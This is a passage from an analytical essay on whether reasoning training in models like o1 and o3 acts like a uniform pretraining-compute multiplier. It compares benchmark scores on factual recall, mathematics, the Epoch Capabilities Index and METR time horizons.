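Shen and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds outside chess. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions, trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the versions with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster. But the experiment used only one model size, so it couldn't test how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues also caution that their numbers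 are not predictions for language models, since their chess networks use a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and don't need general knowledge.

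## Does one multiplier describe the whole model?

A larger pretraining run tends to improve a model at nearly everything. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all six tests in OpenAI's release table, which range from multilingual exams to freelance programming. If reasoning training made o1 equivalent to a GPT-4o with 25 or 85 times the compute, o1's gains should be just as broad. But in its GPT-4.5 announcement, OpenAI describes pretraining and reasoning as separate ways to improve a model. It says more pretraining gives a model broader knowledge and better intuition, while reasoning training helps with complex problems in science, mathematics and logic.

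### How broad were the gains?

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI searched the institute's database for benchmarks with scores for both reasoning models and their presumed base models, then compared the two groups' average scores on each. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks and averaged more than five percentage points higher on most of the others.

A five-point gain can correspond to a small increase in compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o (R = 10), then on the line through their GPQA scores, going from 50% to 55% takes only 1.8 times the compute. The survey is good evidence that most benchmarks improved, but it doesn't establish that each improved by the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute.

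Reasoning models barely beat the trend for ordinary models on GeoBench and Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, though they were far above it on the Mock AIME. In GeoBench, a model sees a photograph and guesses the latitude and longitude where it was taken. The Writing benchmark tests how well a model writes coherent and engaging short fiction.

Ho and Berg suggest three reasons. A program can check a mathematics answer, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal, but judging a story is much harder. Developers have also put a lot of effort into mathematics and probably very little into guessing locations. And GeoBench may depend partly on how well a model interprets images, which longer thinking might not improve.

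None of these reasons predicts the results reliably. VPCT also involves images, yet reasoning models do notably better on it. On AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers, o1 and o3-mini both beat GPT-4.5, despite GPT-4.5's reputation for good writing. Ho and Berg still think limits in vision and how easily answers can be checked matter, but say it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a new test. GeoBench may also resemble tests of factual recall, because a model that has never learned what a region's road signs look like can't work it out by thinking longer.

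The 10% figure probably understates the share of real work that benefited little. Benchmark designers prefer closed questions with easily marked answers, and reasoning models do best on those. However, Epoch AI usually picks benchmarks for their importance to AI progress or their economic relevance.

### Factual recall

On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%, o1 47% and GPT-4o 38.2%. On the AIME math exam, however, o1 scored about twice as high as GPT-4.5.

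In the next table, we apply the earlier two-point method to SimpleQA and two other tests. PersonQA covers publicly known facts about people, and MMMU has exam questions that include images. The PersonQA scores are from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025). We calculated the multiples of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

| Test | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4.5 (%) | o1 (%) | o1's multiple if R = 10 | o1's multiple if R = 5 |
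|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.2 | 62.5 | 47 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| PersonQA | 28 | 78 | 55 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| MMMU | 69.1 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 64 | 18 |

On SimpleQA, o1 performs like a GPT-4o with about twice the pretraining compute. Under the same assumption about GPT-4.5's compute, o1's multiple on AIME is 37 times as large as its multiple on SimpleQA.

The SimpleQA estimate is also much more reliable than the AIME one. o1's score lies between those of the two pretrained models, so the estimate needs no extrapolation. The margin of error on 4,000 questions is about 1.5 points, and the full range of hardware estimates for GPT-4.5's compute gives a multiple of 1.5 to 2.7. The MMMU figure is less certain because GPT-4.5 gained only five points on that test, but it suggests that reasoning can also help with questions that include images.

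The recall scores depend a little on how often a model guesses. o1 answered 47% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 44% incorrectly, so it apparently left about 9% unanswered, whereas GPT-4o attempted nearly all of them. Guessing on the rest would probably have added a point or two to o1's score. OpenAI later listed o1's PersonQA score as 47% instead of 55%, which lowers its multiple from 3.3 to 2.4.

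o3 had ten times as much reasoning training as o1, but this hardly improved recall. o3 scored 49% on SimpleQA (a multiple of 2.8 if R = 10), two points above o1. It answered nearly every question, so the extra points may be lucky guesses. OpenAI reports that o3 makes more claims overall than o1, both correct and incorrect.

The split between mathematics and factual recall is clearest in the smaller reasoning models. o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 on AIME but scored 15% on SimpleQA, far below GPT-4o. o4-mini scored 20% on SimpleQA. OpenAI says it expects smaller models to have less world knowledge. No amount of extra pretraining would make GPT-4o much better at mathematics and much worse at recalling facts.

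### Which answers people preferred

OpenAI also asked people to choose between anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended prompts. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some natural-language tasks. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview doesn't suit every use. According to Ho and Berg, the tasks with minimal improvement were personal writing and editing text.

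In a separate comparison, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the category. This suggests that more pretraining improved answers in ordinary use, whereas o1-preview's multiplier for writing was about 1, or below 1 where people preferred GPT-4o. These votes are weaker evidence about compute than the SimpleQA scores, because people also respond to tone and formatting, which developers adjust in post-training, and OpenAI had developed new techniques to make GPT-4.5's conversation more natural.

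### How far post-training can take a pretrained model

Thousands of open models show a similar divide between knowledge and mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) collects scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed, which approximates the best that current post-training can achieve. It compares this limit with the scores of models that had only been pretrained.

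The pretrained models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, but far below it on MATH level 5. The limit for mathematics also kept rising as post-training improved, while on four of the other five tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, it stayed nearly constant for a given amount of compute.

Model size also matters differently on the two tests. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on MATH rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to only 52%, and larger models kept their advantage. Developers can evidently make a small model very good at competition mathematics, but they haven't found a comparable substitute for size on tests that depend on knowledge.

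These results cover every kind of post-training, so they don't measure reasoning training alone. A pretrained model may also lose marks on MATH because it hasn't been trained to present answers properly. The testing method probably exaggerates the contrast too. The leaderboard's standard software has models write full solutions on MATH, but it scores MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test, by which option the model assigns the highest probability, so reasoning models couldn't write out any reasoning before answering.

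OpenAI tested o1 with reasoning on the original MMLU. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of 57 subjects, but its overall score was only slightly higher, at 90.8% compared with 88.0%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index based on nearly 40 benchmarks rather than on one test that may be unusual. The ECI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. On any one benchmark, a given rise in the index corresponds to a fixed rise in log-odds, so the two-point method works here too.

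The table uses scores that Epoch AI published with data from September 2026. The multiples are again our own.

| Model | ECI | Multiple if R = 10 | Multiple if R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 1 | 1 |
| o1-preview | 135.8 | 6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 10 | 5 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 37 | 13 |
| o3 | 147.1 | about 120 | 28 |

o1's multiple of 37 falls between its results on SimpleQA and AIME, as an average should. It is still very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4.5 runs from 134.9 to 139.4, and moving GPT-4.5 across that range while holding the other scores fixed changes o1's multiple from 180 to 20.

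The choice of base model matters just as much for o3. GPT-4.1 scores 137.5, almost the same as GPT-4.5. If o3 started from GPT-4.1, o3's lead over its base model is about half its lead over GPT-4o, and the compute multiple falls from about 120 to 12.

Any such average also depends on which tests Epoch AI includes. More tests of factual recall would bring o1 closer to GPT-4.5, and more competition mathematics would move it further ahead. Epoch AI switched the index to a new statistical method in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, so the scores may shift a little.

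### Did progress speed up because of o1?

The index also shows progress speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the scores of the best model available at each date. In the best fit, the index rises by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

The estimated turning point is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and its 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before the release. This makes it harder to credit o1 with the change. The method may partly explain the early date. The two fitted lines have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump, and a jump in late 2024 would tend to pull the estimate earlier.

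Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. These lines predicted later scores best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

In the newest version of the ECI trend, scores rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning one, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. That gap is much smaller than o1's 13.9-point lead over GPT-4o, partly because non-reasoning models had improved in the meantime. In December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Epoch AI counts as a non-reasoning model, scored 135.2, so nearly half of o1's lead over GPT-4o didn't require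 reasoning training.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, allowing five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on that kind of setting, which may explain the result, though Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration draw heavily on mathematics and programming.

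Even a clear break in the trend couldn't isolate the effect of o1's training. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers started using more inference compute, doing more reinforcement learning and having models write out their reasoning. It also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its later trend includes the effects of anything else developers improved.

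### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures performance by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length refers to the human expert's time, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for an hour.

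On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon was 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 22 for o1-preview, 39 for o1 and 91 for o3. In a quick test of an early version of GPT-4.5, METR estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes. If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, o1's multiple is 17 and o3's is 87 with R = 10, or 7 and 23 with R = 5. We calculated these multiples ourselves, and the GPT-4.5 result is provisional.

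o1's multiple is fairly modest because GPT-4.5 came close to it on these tasks. The uncertainty is large, though. The intervals for GPT-4o (4 to 18 minutes) and o1 (18 to 84) just touch, although, as with AIME, the shared tasks make the ranking more certain.

The results also changed when METR updated its tasks and software. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), o3's horizon rose to about two hours, while GPT-4o's fell to 5 or 6 minutes. o3's lead grew from about tenfold to about twentyfold without any change to either model. Running the original tasks on the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78. A later correction to the curve fitting, described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

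Time horizons have grown faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to October 2024, just after o1-preview, which matches the arrival of reasoning models better than the ECI's break in April does. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

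This measure can't isolate reasoning training either, because o3 also learned to use tools, which matters a lot on long tasks. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.
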